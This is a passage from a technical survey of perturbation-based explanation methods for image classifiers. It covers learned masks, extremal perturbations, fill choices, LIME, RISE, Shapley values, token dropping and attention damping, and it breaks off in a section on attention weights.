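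$$x_m(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,r(u)$$

With blur, the mask sets how strongly each pixel is blurred. A value of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 0 blurs it with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 10 pixels. Fong and Vedaldi use blur for most of their results.

They then set up two optimisation problems. The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class probability drop, and the preservation game for the smallest region that keeps it high:

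$$\text{deletion:}\quad \min_m\; \lambda \sum_u (1 - m(u)) + p_c(x_m)$$

$$\text{preservation:}\quad \min_m\; \lambda \sum_u m(u) - p_c(x_m)$$

The sum measures how much the mask hides (or keeps), and $\lambda$ sets how much a pixel costs in units of probability.

The two games can select different regions of the same photograph. Suppose it shows two cats, and either is enough for the network to output "cat". The deletion game has to hide both, while the preservation game keeps only the smaller one. Now suppose there is one cat, and the network needs both its face and its body. The deletion game hides whichever is smaller, while the preservation game keeps both. Fong and Vedaldi overlook this difference when they describe the face of a Pekinese, found by deletion, as a "minimally sufficient" part. Their experiment shows that the network fails without the face, but testing whether the face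 alone is enough would require the preservation game.

In the supplement to their paper, Fong and Vedaldi report that deletion gave better-looking heatmaps than preservation. They reason that a photograph always contains some evidence for the class, which a mask can remove. But if the class probability starts low, the preservation game has to amplify weak evidence, which is hard to do without exploiting quirks of the network.

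Gradient descent solves either problem, usually in 300 steps. The method therefore needs the network's gradients, although both problems are defined only in terms of inputs and outputs. The search starts from a disc in the middle of the photograph, just large enough to suppress the class probability by 99%. Other starting masks, including random ones, worked less well, which suggests that the result depends on the starting mask.

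### Masks that fool the network

Without further constraints, the optimiser lowers the network's output by drawing adversarial patterns, which change the output drastically without changing what a person would say the image shows. It can do this because the mask has a free value for every pixel. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it was supposed to hide a pole but instead put sharp marks in the sky. Both masks lowered the outputs, but neither identified a region that the network normally relies on. Replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise makes this more likely than blurring them, because it creates sharp contrasts.

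Fong and Vedaldi block these solutions in several ways. They give the mask only 28 by 28 cells, enlarge it eightfold and blur it, so that it cannot contain fine detail. They shift the photograph by a few random pixels at each step, which spoils any pattern that works only in one exact position. And they add a penalty on total variation, the amount by which neighbouring mask values differ. The full deletion objective is

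$$\min_m\; \lambda_1 \sum_u (1 - m(u)) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[p_c(x^\tau_m)\big]$$

where $x^\tau$ is the photograph shifted by $\tau$. With their default of $\beta = 3$, a jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring cells costs 1. Four steps of 0.25 cost only $4 \times 0.25^3 \approx 0.06$, so the mask comes out as smooth blobs.

Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the heatmaps were poor for very small objects, and they blame the area and smoothness penalties. These penalties also rule out the masks that would pick out scattered fine texture, so the method is unlikely to find such texture even if a network relies on it.

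The tendency towards artefacts proved useful for detecting photographs altered to fool the network. Fong and Vedaldi's masks for these photographs looked abnormal, and a classifier given only the heatmaps could tell altered photographs from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy. Applying the mask to an altered photograph restored the network's original prediction in about 41% of 5,000 cases.

### What the masks found

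A mask is an edit to the photograph, so anyone can test what it implies. The finding about the spoon and "chocolate sauce" came from such a test. Fong and Vedaldi were surprised that the mask covered the spoon, so they manually blurred boxes over the spoon and the jar and compared the effects. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed to be true of the ones they looked at. In a photograph of a truck, a competing heatmap method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850.

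Fong and Vedaldi ran a similar test on a larger scale. For each heatmap they drew boxes around the hot region at several thresholds, blurred each box and measured the drop in probability. Of the methods compared, their masks needed the smallest boxes on average to suppress the output by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. This test favours their method, because they had optimised the masks to suppress the same network's output with the same fill. A fairer test used 5,000 photographs and simplified, black-and-white versions of the masks. These suppressed the output with constant colour and noise as well as with blur, so their effect was not specific to blurring.

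Heatmaps can also suggest general hypotheses. Fong and Vedaldi had the impression that animals' faces mattered more than their feet, and they checked it on 3,558 images from 76 animal classes in which the eyes and feet were labelled. They averaged the mask values in a 5 by 5 pixel window around each label. In a deletion mask, a low value means that the optimiser hid the spot. The eyes had lower values than the feet in all 76 classes. The value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. The average ratio was about 4 for small mammals and 2 for reptiles and amphibians. Some of the gap may come from position, because the search starts from a central disc and feet often lie near the edge of a photograph. The averages don't separate this effect from how much the network relies on each feature.

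The masks did less well on tests against human labels. They were better than Grad-CAM at drawing boxes around objects in ImageNet, with errors of 43% to 44% against about 48%. To get these results, Fong and Vedaldi had the mask suppress the five most likely classes together, which made it cover more of the object. In the pointing game on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects, the mask's hottest point lay on the right object in 37.49% of cases, against 41.10% for Grad-CAM. Always choosing the centre of the image gives 27.93%. On the difficult images, where the object is small and has other kinds of object around it, the two methods were nearly equal (30.64% and 30.59%).

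Fong and Vedaldi had expected a weak result, because the deletion game is meant to find a minimal part or a misleading association, and either may lie off the object and count as a miss, as the spoon would. But their experiments suggest that this is only part of the reason. They also slid a small blurred disc across each image and recorded how much the output fell at each position. This simpler procedure, which also measures deletion, scored 45.41%. They conclude that blur is a sound choice of fill and that their implementation has difficulty with the task.

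### A fixed area instead of a penalty

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, identify a deeper problem with the objective. It adds a probability, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Two people who choose different values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ get different masks for the same photograph, with no way to show which is right.

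Their solution is to fix the area in advance. Among all sufficiently smooth masks $\mathcal{M}$ that keep a fraction $a$ of the image, they look for the one with the highest class score. They call it an extremal perturbation:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \text{area}(m) = a} s_c(x_m)$$

They then repeat the search for several areas and report the smallest one at which the score reaches a chosen level $s_0$, usually the score of the untouched photograph:

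$$a^* = \min \{\, a : s_c(x_{m_a}) \ge s_0 \,\}$$

This is the preservation game again. They also run the deletion game, and a hybrid that rewards a high score when only the region is visible and a low score when only the rest is visible.

Gradient descent needs a way to hold the area steady. Penalising the wrong total isn't enough, since a mask with the value 0.4 everywhere has the right total for $a = 0.4$ and selects nothing. Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a list $r_a$ that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones:

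$$R_a(m) = \| \text{sort}(m) - r_a \|^2$$

For five pixels and $a = 0.4$, the target list is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask whose sorted values are (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9) has a loss of 0.15, while the uniform mask has a loss of 1.2. The loss pushes the two highest values towards 1 and the others towards 0, wherever they are in the image. This loss also has a weight $\lambda$, but Fong and colleagues make it as large as the numerics allow, so that the loss acts as a constraint and the exact value of $\lambda$ hardly affects which mask is selected.

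Smoothness gets similar treatment. Ordinary blurring lowers the peaks of a mask. A kernel with the weights (0.5, 1, 0.5), scaled to add up to one, turns the values (0, 1, 0) into (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), and no pixel is fully visible any more. Fong and colleagues replace the sum with a maximum:

$$m(u) = \max_v\; k(u - v)\,\bar{m}(v)$$

The same values now become (0.5, 1, 0.5). The peak stays at 1, and the mask never changes faster from pixel to pixel than the kernel does. A maximum passes a gradient back to only one of its inputs, so in practice they use a smooth version, an average that gives large values most of the weight.

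### What extremality implies

If $m_{a^*}$ really is the best mask of its size, the result covers many edits at once. The marked region is enough to reach the score, and no smaller region is:

$$\text{area}(m) < a^* \;\Rightarrow\; s_c(x_m) < s_0 \qquad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}$$

Running the network once on the masked photograph shows whether the region is enough. The claim that no smaller region is enough rests on a failed search, and gradient descent on a deep network can miss the optimum. The result is also limited to smooth masks and one fill. Scattered pixels might be enough with less area, but $\mathcal{M}$ excludes them. Fong and colleagues also tried only six areas for their illustrations (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), so when they report an $a^*$ of 20%, the true minimum could be 11%.

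The sequence of areas is still informative. For one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher class score than showing all of it. At 5%, the masks tended to select distinctive parts, such as the fretboard of a banjo or an elephant's tusk, and by 20% they often covered the whole object. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards $a^*$. Fong and colleagues infer that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. If they used the same six areas here, the test was often easy to pass. When $a^*$ is 10%, for example, there is only one smaller area, so there is no other smaller area to compare it with.

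For the pointing game they had to turn black-and-white masks into something with a hottest point. They added up the masks for four small areas and blurred the sum, so that the pixels that belong to every mask come out hottest. The results in the preprint differ from those that Fong and colleagues published at the ICCV conference, where they used the hybrid game:

| Share of hits | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
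|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations, preprint (preservation game, mean of three runs) | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Extremal perturbations, conference version (hybrid game) | 88.7% | 86.3% | 53.4% | 55.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |

VOC is an older and easier dataset with 20 classes. In both versions, extremal perturbations beat Grad-CAM only on VOC with VGG-16. These figures are not comparable with the 37.49% from 2017, which came from another network and about half of the COCO validation images. They show that learned masks can come close to Grad-CAM at pointing, but with much more computation, since a set of masks takes 1,600 iterations.

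In Facebook's source code for TorchRay, the library that accompanies the paper, the default is a single area of 10% and 800 iterations. With those settings the function returns the best 10% it can find, which may be more or less than the network needs. To get $a^*$, users have to supply a range of areas and compare the scores themselves.

### Hiding channels instead of pixels

The same procedure works inside the network. Fong and colleagues take a layer of GoogLeNet with 528 feature maps and learn a mask that either keeps each map whole or sets it to zero. They then look for the smallest number of maps that restores the original class score. For a photograph of a Leonberg dog, 25 maps were enough. The other examples in the paper needed between 10 and 35.

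A list of channel numbers doesn't show a viewer what the channels respond to, so Fong and colleagues generate an image that strongly activates the selected channels and compare it with one generated from all channels. They also average the masks over all validation images of a class to find its most important channel. The channels found for chickadees and African elephants appeared to respond to features specific to those animals, though the evidence is a visual inspection of a few examples. The fill is a problem here too, because later layers have probably never received an input in which some 500 of the 528 feature maps were zero, so their response may not reflect normal operation.

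### More than one answer

An extremal mask need not be unique. In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) point out that Fong and colleagues compute the mask for each area from scratch, so the 10% mask may lie far from the 5% mask. Byra and Skibbe instead train a small network for each photograph that takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired area and returns the mask value at that pixel. The region then grows smoothly as the area increases. But when they retrained this network from different random starting weights, some photographs yielded masks that didn't overlap at all, and each looked like a plausible explanation.

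Byra and Skibbe turned this into a method by penalising overlap with the masks already found. For a photograph of a boat, the first masks showed parts of the boat and later ones showed water and sky. Across 752 ImageNet images, the share of the mask that lay on the object fell from 68% for the first mask to 42% for the second and 30% for the third. The later masks suggest that the network could often classify an image from the object's surroundings, which someone who saw only the first mask would have missed.

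Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, learn masks for vision transformers and convolutional networks alike, with a method called SEAMS. Instead of maximising a score, the optimiser tries to keep an output $g$ as close as possible to its value for the untouched photograph, while a budget $\alpha$ limits how much of the image stays visible:

$$\min_{M,\,\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\,\| g(\tilde{x}) - g(x) \|^2 + \lambda \alpha$$

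Here $\tilde{x}$ is the masked photograph after random crops, rotations and colour changes, which serve the same purpose as the 2017 jitter. The output can be a class probability, the final state of [CLS] or the patch tokens. For a basket of strawberries, the mask tends to keep one or a few of them, just as the preservation game keeps only one of two cats. Trędowicz and colleagues warn against reading the mask as a map of importance, because the strawberries it leaves out may matter just as much.

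Repeated runs on the same network gave similar masks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Masks for a small vision transformer and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.33. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two architectures rely on different evidence. That is plausible, but given Byra and Skibbe's boat example, both networks might be able to use several regions, with the optimiser selecting a different one for each network.

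In a test that kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest by interpolation, ViT-B/16's average class probability was 74.2% with SEAMS and 23.7% with extremal perturbations. The gap suggests that extremal masks can be far from the best choice when the fill changes. Both methods took 40 to 50 seconds per image, although SEAMS still did well when limited to about 5 seconds.

*DD-CAM* (2026) searches for a minimal sufficient set of patch tokens by testing combinations, without using gradients. It removes tokens at the input to a transformer's last layer and always keeps [CLS]. The earlier layers have already passed information from every patch into [CLS], so a small set of patches may look sufficient only because [CLS] contains most of the evidence.

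### What to put in the hole

All of these results depend on the fill. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) includes a photograph of a bird whose outline remains visible after the bird's region is blurred, greyed out or covered with noise. A network that recognises the outline still has evidence of the bird. In the preservation game, this remaining information makes the required region look smaller than it is, since the blurred 90% of a photograph still supplies colours and a rough layout. Trędowicz and colleagues add a heavily distorted copy of the photograph to the blur, partly to stop the mask from relying on that information. But the copy's share of the fill equals the budget $\alpha$, which started at 25% and ended below 2% on average when they preserved a class probability, leaving almost pure blur. They state that the region is sufficient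 only together with the fill.

A generative model can fill the hidden region with plausible content instead. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) introduced this for learned masks with FIDO, a method that learns a probability of dropping each pixel. On a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO highlighted the net around the fish, which an earlier masking method had missed. The 2019 work used a similar model in Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game, where it replaced objects with realistic background. The model failed to generate a background around an isolated object, and the deletion masks consistently did better than FIDO's preservation masks. Generative fills therefore suit deletion best, but the recent methods for transformers mostly use the preservation game.

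Such fills are appealing because they keep the edited photograph close to what the network saw in training. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that replaced lesions with healthy-looking tissue for this reason. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses the same kind of fill in LIME, which hides random combinations of image segments and by default fills each one with its average colour.

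But a generative model's learned biases can influence the mask. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that generative fills constrain the result too strongly, and proposes a statistical substitute for the missing pixels. Large gaps are a particular risk. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tests heatmaps by using a diffusion model to repaint their hot regions as another class. It repaints at most half the image, because beyond that the model often just adds another object.

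One safeguard is to repeat the experiment with a different fill. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), a study of which objects matter to models that describe photographs, removed the objects with one generative model and then with another of a different type. Its main finding held both times. For a learned mask, one can hide the same region with several fills, as Fong and Vedaldi did in 2017, or relearn the mask with each fill and check whether it covers the same region.

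## Averaging over random masks: RISE and related black-box methods

Fong and Vedaldi's optimiser needs the network's gradients, which are unavailable to someone who can reach a classifier only through a web service. That person can only send edited images and read the outputs. The simplest method that works under these conditions is sliding-window occlusion, which moves a blank square across the image and uses the drop in the class score at each position as the heatmap value there. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 64 by 64 pixel square in steps of 8 pixels, which gives 441 positions on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

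No single square size suits every object. A square that covers a small bird also covers part of the branch around it, so the heatmap highlights both, while a horse that fills the frame is never fully hidden. The method also hides only one place at a time. If a photograph shows two cats and either is enough for the network's prediction, covering one doesn't change the score, so the heatmap shows both as unimportant.

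LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides several regions at once. For images, it first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random sets of them, records the class score each time, and fits a linear model to the results. Let $u(S)$ be the score when only the superpixels in the set $S$ are visible. LIME looks for the coefficients $\beta_i$ that minimise

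$$\sum_{S} w_S \Big[\,u(S) - \beta_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i\,\Big]^2 + R(\beta)$$

The weight $w_S$ is larger for edited images that are closer to the original, and the penalty $R$ keeps the explanation short by pushing small coefficients to zero. Each superpixel's heat is its coefficient. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* used the default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples, out of about $10^{15}$ possible sets of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues left open the question of how many samples to use.

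The superpixels are a weak point, because the algorithm that draws them doesn't use the network. LIME uses Quick-Shift by default, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that other algorithms led to different explanations of a malaria classifier. *LIMEcraft* (2021) adds that noise in the image distorts the superpixels and that they work badly for partly covered objects. Its method lets users draw the regions by hand, which helps with those problems but also lets the user's expectations influence the explanation.

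The linear model can fail too. Suppose the score is 1 when at least one of the two cats is visible and 0 otherwise. If LIME gives equal weight to all eight combinations of showing or hiding the two cats and the grass, and uses no penalty, the best fit is 0.25 plus 0.5 for each visible cat. This predicts 1.25 when both cats are visible and 0.25 when neither is.

### The expected score when a pixel is kept

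RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) needs neither superpixels nor a fitted model. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel $i$ as the score one should expect from a randomly masked image, given that the mask $M$ keeps that pixel:

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_M\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\big] = \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, P[M = m \mid M_i = 1]$$

The conditional probability is the joint probability $P[M = m,\, M_i = 1]$ divided by $P[M_i = 1]$. The joint probability equals $P[M = m]$ if mask $m$ keeps the pixel and zero if it doesn't, so one can write it as $m_i\, P[M = m]$. And since $M_i$ is either 0 or 1, the divisor $P[M_i = 1]$ is simply its mean, $\mathbb{E}[M_i]$. This gives

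$$S_i = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m_i\, P[M = m]$$

Nobody can run the network on every possible mask, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random and takes the average:

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]\, N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I \odot M^{(n)})\, M_i^{(n)}$$

The heatmap is therefore a sum of the masks themselves, each weighted by the score that the network gave to what it left visible.

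In the two-cat photograph there are eight possible masks over the three regions. Four of them keep cat A, and all four score 1, so A gets 1, as does B. Four masks keep the grass, and three of those also keep a cat, so the grass gets $3 / (0.5 \cdot 8) = 0.75$, although it has no effect on the score. RISE doesn't subtract the average score without the region, so a raw RISE value is not the region's contribution. When software rescales the heatmap to fill its colour range, the grass becomes the coldest spot and this offset is no longer visible.

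### How to make the masks

The derivation allows each pixel to be masked independently. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid this because slight changes in pixel values can greatly change a network's output, as in adversarial images. Masking pixels independently would also give $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks, and a larger space needs more samples for a good estimate.

RISE builds each mask from a 7 by 7 grid, keeping each cell with probability 0.5, which gives $2^{49}$ possible grids. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which makes the transitions between kept and hidden cells soft. It then crops a 224 by 224 pixel square at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in different places from mask to mask. Multiplying the photograph by the mask dims the hidden parts to black.

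The soft edges avoid giving the network sharp outlines that were never in the photograph, and they make the heatmap smooth. But the masks no longer match the definition exactly, because it assumes that a pixel is either kept or hidden, and a half-dimmed pixel now counts half. Because neighbouring pixels are nearly always hidden together, the heatmap can't separate details much smaller than a 32-pixel-wide cell.

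### Results, cost and noise

On the ImageNet validation photographs, RISE had the best deletion and insertion scores of the four methods that Petsiuk and colleagues compared:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
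| RISE (mean of three runs) | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. RISE's lead over Grad-CAM is notable because Grad-CAM uses the network's internals. Its lead over LIME is harder to interpret, since LIME had 1,000 samples while RISE had 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. For deletion on VGG-16, RISE leads LIME by only 0.0034, and the standard deviation across RISE's runs was 0.0025. Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed both scores, which are computed by hiding and restoring pixels, much as RISE's heatmaps are.

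In the pointing game on ResNet50, RISE scored below CAM, hitting the labelled object in 88.94% of cases on VOC, against 90.60% for CAM, and in 55.58% on COCO, against 58.4%. CAM doesn't apply to an unmodified VGG-16, and on that network RISE beat every method it was compared with, scoring 87.33% on VOC and 50.71% on COCO. The comparison left out Grad-CAM, which Fong and colleagues later measured at 54.2% on COCO with VGG-16, so RISE's first place may have depended on which methods were included.

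The method works for any output that is a single number. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a captioning network that had produced "A horse and carriage on a city street", using the probability of each next word as the score. They got separate heatmaps for "horse" and "carriage", and one for "white", which wasn't in the caption.

RISE runs the network thousands of times to produce one heatmap, far more than Grad-CAM does. The runs are independent, so a machine with enough processors can do them in parallel. Even with that many runs, the heatmaps can be noisy. Petsiuk and colleagues show failures in which RISE picked up the important features but also highlighted patches of the background, and they say that objects of varying sizes make this worse.

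Some of the noise comes from dividing by the expected number of times a pixel is visible instead of the actual number. With 8,000 on-or-off masks, a pixel is visible about 4,000 times, give or take 45, but the formula always divides by 4,000. A pixel that happens to be visible 1% more often than expected therefore looks about 1% more important. If the object is large and most masks leave enough of it in view, the real differences between pixels may be no bigger than that. Dividing by the actual count removes this error.

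*GeoXplain* (2026), which describes a system for explaining the output of weather models, measures the noise directly by comparing RISE heatmaps from independent draws of masks. Their average correlation was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024, so two people who each run the model a thousand times on the same forecast can still get visibly different heatmaps. The check covered only nine case variants, and photographs may need a different number of masks.

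### Three choices behind every removal method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes part of the input, which output it watches, and how it summarises the effects. The methods for images mostly watch the same thing, the network's prediction for one photograph. One can also watch the prediction's error against the true label, which shows whether a region made the network more or less correct. For the methods here, the other two choices are:

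| Method | How it removes a region | How it summarises the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window occlusion | Sets it to zero | Drop in score when only that region goes |
| LIME for images | Sets it to a default, such as grey | Coefficient in a linear model |
| RISE | Sets it to zero | Average score when the region stays |
| SHAP | Averages over values the region might have had | Shapley value |
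| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | Blurs it | A small region whose removal lowers the score |

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. Here the regions are the players and the class score is the winnings. The regions join one at a time, and each receives the average change in score at the moment it joins, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big)$$

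$D$ is the set of all $d$ regions, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ join before region $i$. In the two-cat photograph, a cat raises the score from 0 to 1 if it joins before the other cat, which happens in half the orders, so each cat gets 0.5. The grass gets 0. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values have the completeness property, and the baseline here is the fully hidden image.

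For comparison, suppose the network needs both A and B, say the face and the body of a single cat. The four summaries then give these values for A, B and the grass:

| Summary | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| LIME (equal weights, no penalty) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| RISE | 1, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

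Occlusion misses the evidence in one case and counts it twice in the other. LIME and the Shapley value give the same answer in both cases, although the network behaves differently. RISE's raw scores differ, but its two heatmaps are identical once software rescales the scores to the full colour range. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) makes the related criticism that perturbation methods usually reduce their results to one score per region. This discards the information in the masked runs about which regions can replace each other.

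RISE and LIME are closely related. Under the conditions in the table, and with each region hidden half the time, a RISE value is the average score over all masks plus half the LIME coefficient. With the same regions and fill, the two methods would rank the regions identically. Their heatmaps differ in practice because LIME uses superpixels, unequal weights and a penalty.

On removal, Covert and colleagues argue that a method should average the network's output over everything that could plausibly have been in the hidden region, given what remains visible:

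$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

"Explaining by Removing" shows that only one way of removing features is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, which is to average the model's output over the values the missing features could take, given the features that remain. By this standard, blur doesn't fully remove a region, since a large smooth object such as a mountain survives it. Black pixels remove the content but put a black shape in its place. Computing the average exactly is impractical for photographs, but filling the region with a generative model is one way to approximate it.

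The summaries also differ in how many model runs they need. Occlusion needs one per region. LIME, RISE and the Shapley value all need $2^d$ for an exact answer, so they rely on sampling. In *Explaining a Vision Transformer*, for instance, the software library shapiq computes Shapley values by treating patches as players. Treating all 196 patches of a standard ViT as separate players would give about $10^{59}$ sets to try.

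### Dropping tokens

A convolutional network requires a full rectangle of pixels, so masked regions must be filled with something. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) studies how these fills distort explanations, and cites evidence that convolutional networks lose accuracy faster than vision transformers when large regions are missing. A transformer can also run without the masked patches, with no fill at all, because it accepts a sequence of any length.

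*Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) builds a version of RISE on this property. Its method, TIS, discards half of the 196 patch tokens after the model has added the position vectors but before the first layer, so the remaining 98 keep their positions in the image. The network processes these 98 tokens, and the class probability becomes the weight $w_j$ of that mask.

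The masks are not random. TIS collects the activations of every layer, groups them into 1,024 clusters, and for each cluster keeps the 98 tokens with the highest values. Tokens that respond alike therefore tend to stay or go together, which tends to produce masks that follow objects. Some tokens appear in many more masks than others, so TIS divides by the actual count:

$$\text{TIS}_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, M_{ij}}{\sum_j M_{ij}}$$

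TIS is not a black-box method, because it reads the activations. It needs fewer runs than RISE, and each run takes less computation because it handles only half the tokens. Englebert and colleagues used 1,024 masks for TIS and 4,000 for RISE, and they report good results for TIS with as few as 128. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ViT-Base and an average-colour fill, TIS had an insertion score of 0.52 and a deletion score of 0.10, compared with 0.46 and 0.16 for RISE. In the pointing game, TIS scored 82.3% and RISE 75.3%. However, RISE's heatmaps changed less than those of any other method tested when the photograph changed slightly.

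Dropping tokens avoids black shapes but still produces unusual input, because ViT-Base normally processes all 196 patches, not a sequence of 98. TIS also doesn't work directly on transformers that merge patches in a hierarchy, such as the Swin transformer.

One example in the paper shows a bird labelled as a kite. ViT-Base gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" 0.0004. The TIS heatmap for "bald eagle" covered the bird, and the one for "kite" covered the background. Englebert and colleagues take this as proof that the method is strongly class-specific. But the softmax could also explain the result, as with the white wool and the cow, because hiding the bird lowers the eagle's score and so raises the probability of "kite". When they removed the softmax, they could make the "kite" heatmap cover the bird, but the heatmaps became less class-specific.

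*Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) applies token removal to medical images. Its method, Token Insight, discards critical tokens one by one until the prediction changes. This produces a list of patches whose joint removal changes the diagnosis, so the method can handle evidence that appears in two places, which single-patch occlusion would miss.

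### Damping attention

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *AtMan*, keep every token but reduce the attention it receives. They designed the method for large generative models, for which gradients take too much memory and LIME takes too many runs. AtMan multiplies the attention scores for one token at a time by $1 - f$ in every layer and head, before the softmax, and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting a chosen output. They set $f = 0.9$, which shrinks the scores to a tenth. For the text "Ben likes to eat burgers and", with "fries" as the next word, reducing attention to "burgers" hurt the prediction most.

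Damping one image patch often changes little, because neighbouring patches show the same object. AtMan therefore also damps every patch whose embedding has a cosine similarity $s$ of at least 0.7 to that of the chosen patch, multiplying its attention score by $1 - fs$. A patch with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28% of its score. The method needs one run per token, or 144 runs for an image in MAGMA, the image-and-text model used in the tests.

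Multiplication doesn't suppress attention to every token. It moves scores towards zero, which raises a token's weight after the softmax if its score was negative. Deiseroth and colleagues report that masking tokens completely worked less well, so the milder change still seems worthwhile.

AtMan's main advantage is that it saves memory. It needs about as much as an ordinary run of the model, while the gradient-based method of Chefer and colleagues needs more than twice that and couldn't explain a model with 34 billion parameters with 80 GB of memory. AtMan took 1 to 3 seconds of computing per image, roughly ten times as long as Chefer's method where both could run. On 27,871 labelled photographs, its heatmaps matched the outlines of the objects with a mean average precision of 65.5%, compared with 58.3% for Chefer's. This score measures agreement with human annotations, and Deiseroth and colleagues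 didn't test whether the model needed the highlighted patches.

### Current uses

Recent work still uses RISE, largely where other methods are unsuitable. *TriggerNet* (2025), a system for detecting red palm mites on plants, recommends it for object detectors whose interface does not expose gradients. It also compares RISE heatmaps with Grad-CAM's and flags photographs in which RISE keeps highlighting the background. Detectors output boxes as well as classes, so applying RISE to them requires a different score. D-RISE, a 2021 extension by Petsiuk and others, weights each mask by how closely the detections on the masked image match the original detection in both position and class. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, list D-CLOSE and BODEM among the later methods for detectors.

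Innani, You and colleagues (2026) value these methods in pathology because they work on commercial products whose makers don't reveal the network (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*). But a microscope slide can contain billions of pixels, and RISE needs thousands of runs for each slide. Black patches also distort the heatmap because they look unlike any tissue the network has seen. To run faster, one later method replaces RISE's plain average with a measure of statistical dependence between each region and the output, which needs fewer masks, according to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*.

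*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks as a control. It compares RISE with methods that use gradients or attention to explain networks that detect manufacturing defects. If such a method is no more faithful than RISE, it has gained nothing from its access to the network's internals.

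## Reading attention weights: raw attention, rollout and attention flow

A transformer computes its attention weights every time it runs, so a heatmap made from them needs no masks, gradients or extra runs. The weights also look like an explanation, since the largest weight in the [CLS] row seems to mark the patch that mattered most.

A toy transformer has two layers, one head per layer and three tokens, [CLS] and the patches a and b. In layer 1, [CLS] attends 0.8 to a and 0.2 to b, and both patches attend only to a. In layer 2, [CLS] attends 0.2 to a and 0.8 to b. Anyone who plots the last layer's weights, as is usual, will conclude that the prediction depended mostly on b.

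That conclusion ignores the value vectors, which can push a class score up or down. Suppose that at full weight, a's value vector would add 5 to the "cat" score and nothing to the "dog" score, while b's would take 0.5 from "cat" and add 1 to "dog". With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the contributions are:

| | Attention weight | Contribution to "cat" | Contribution to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
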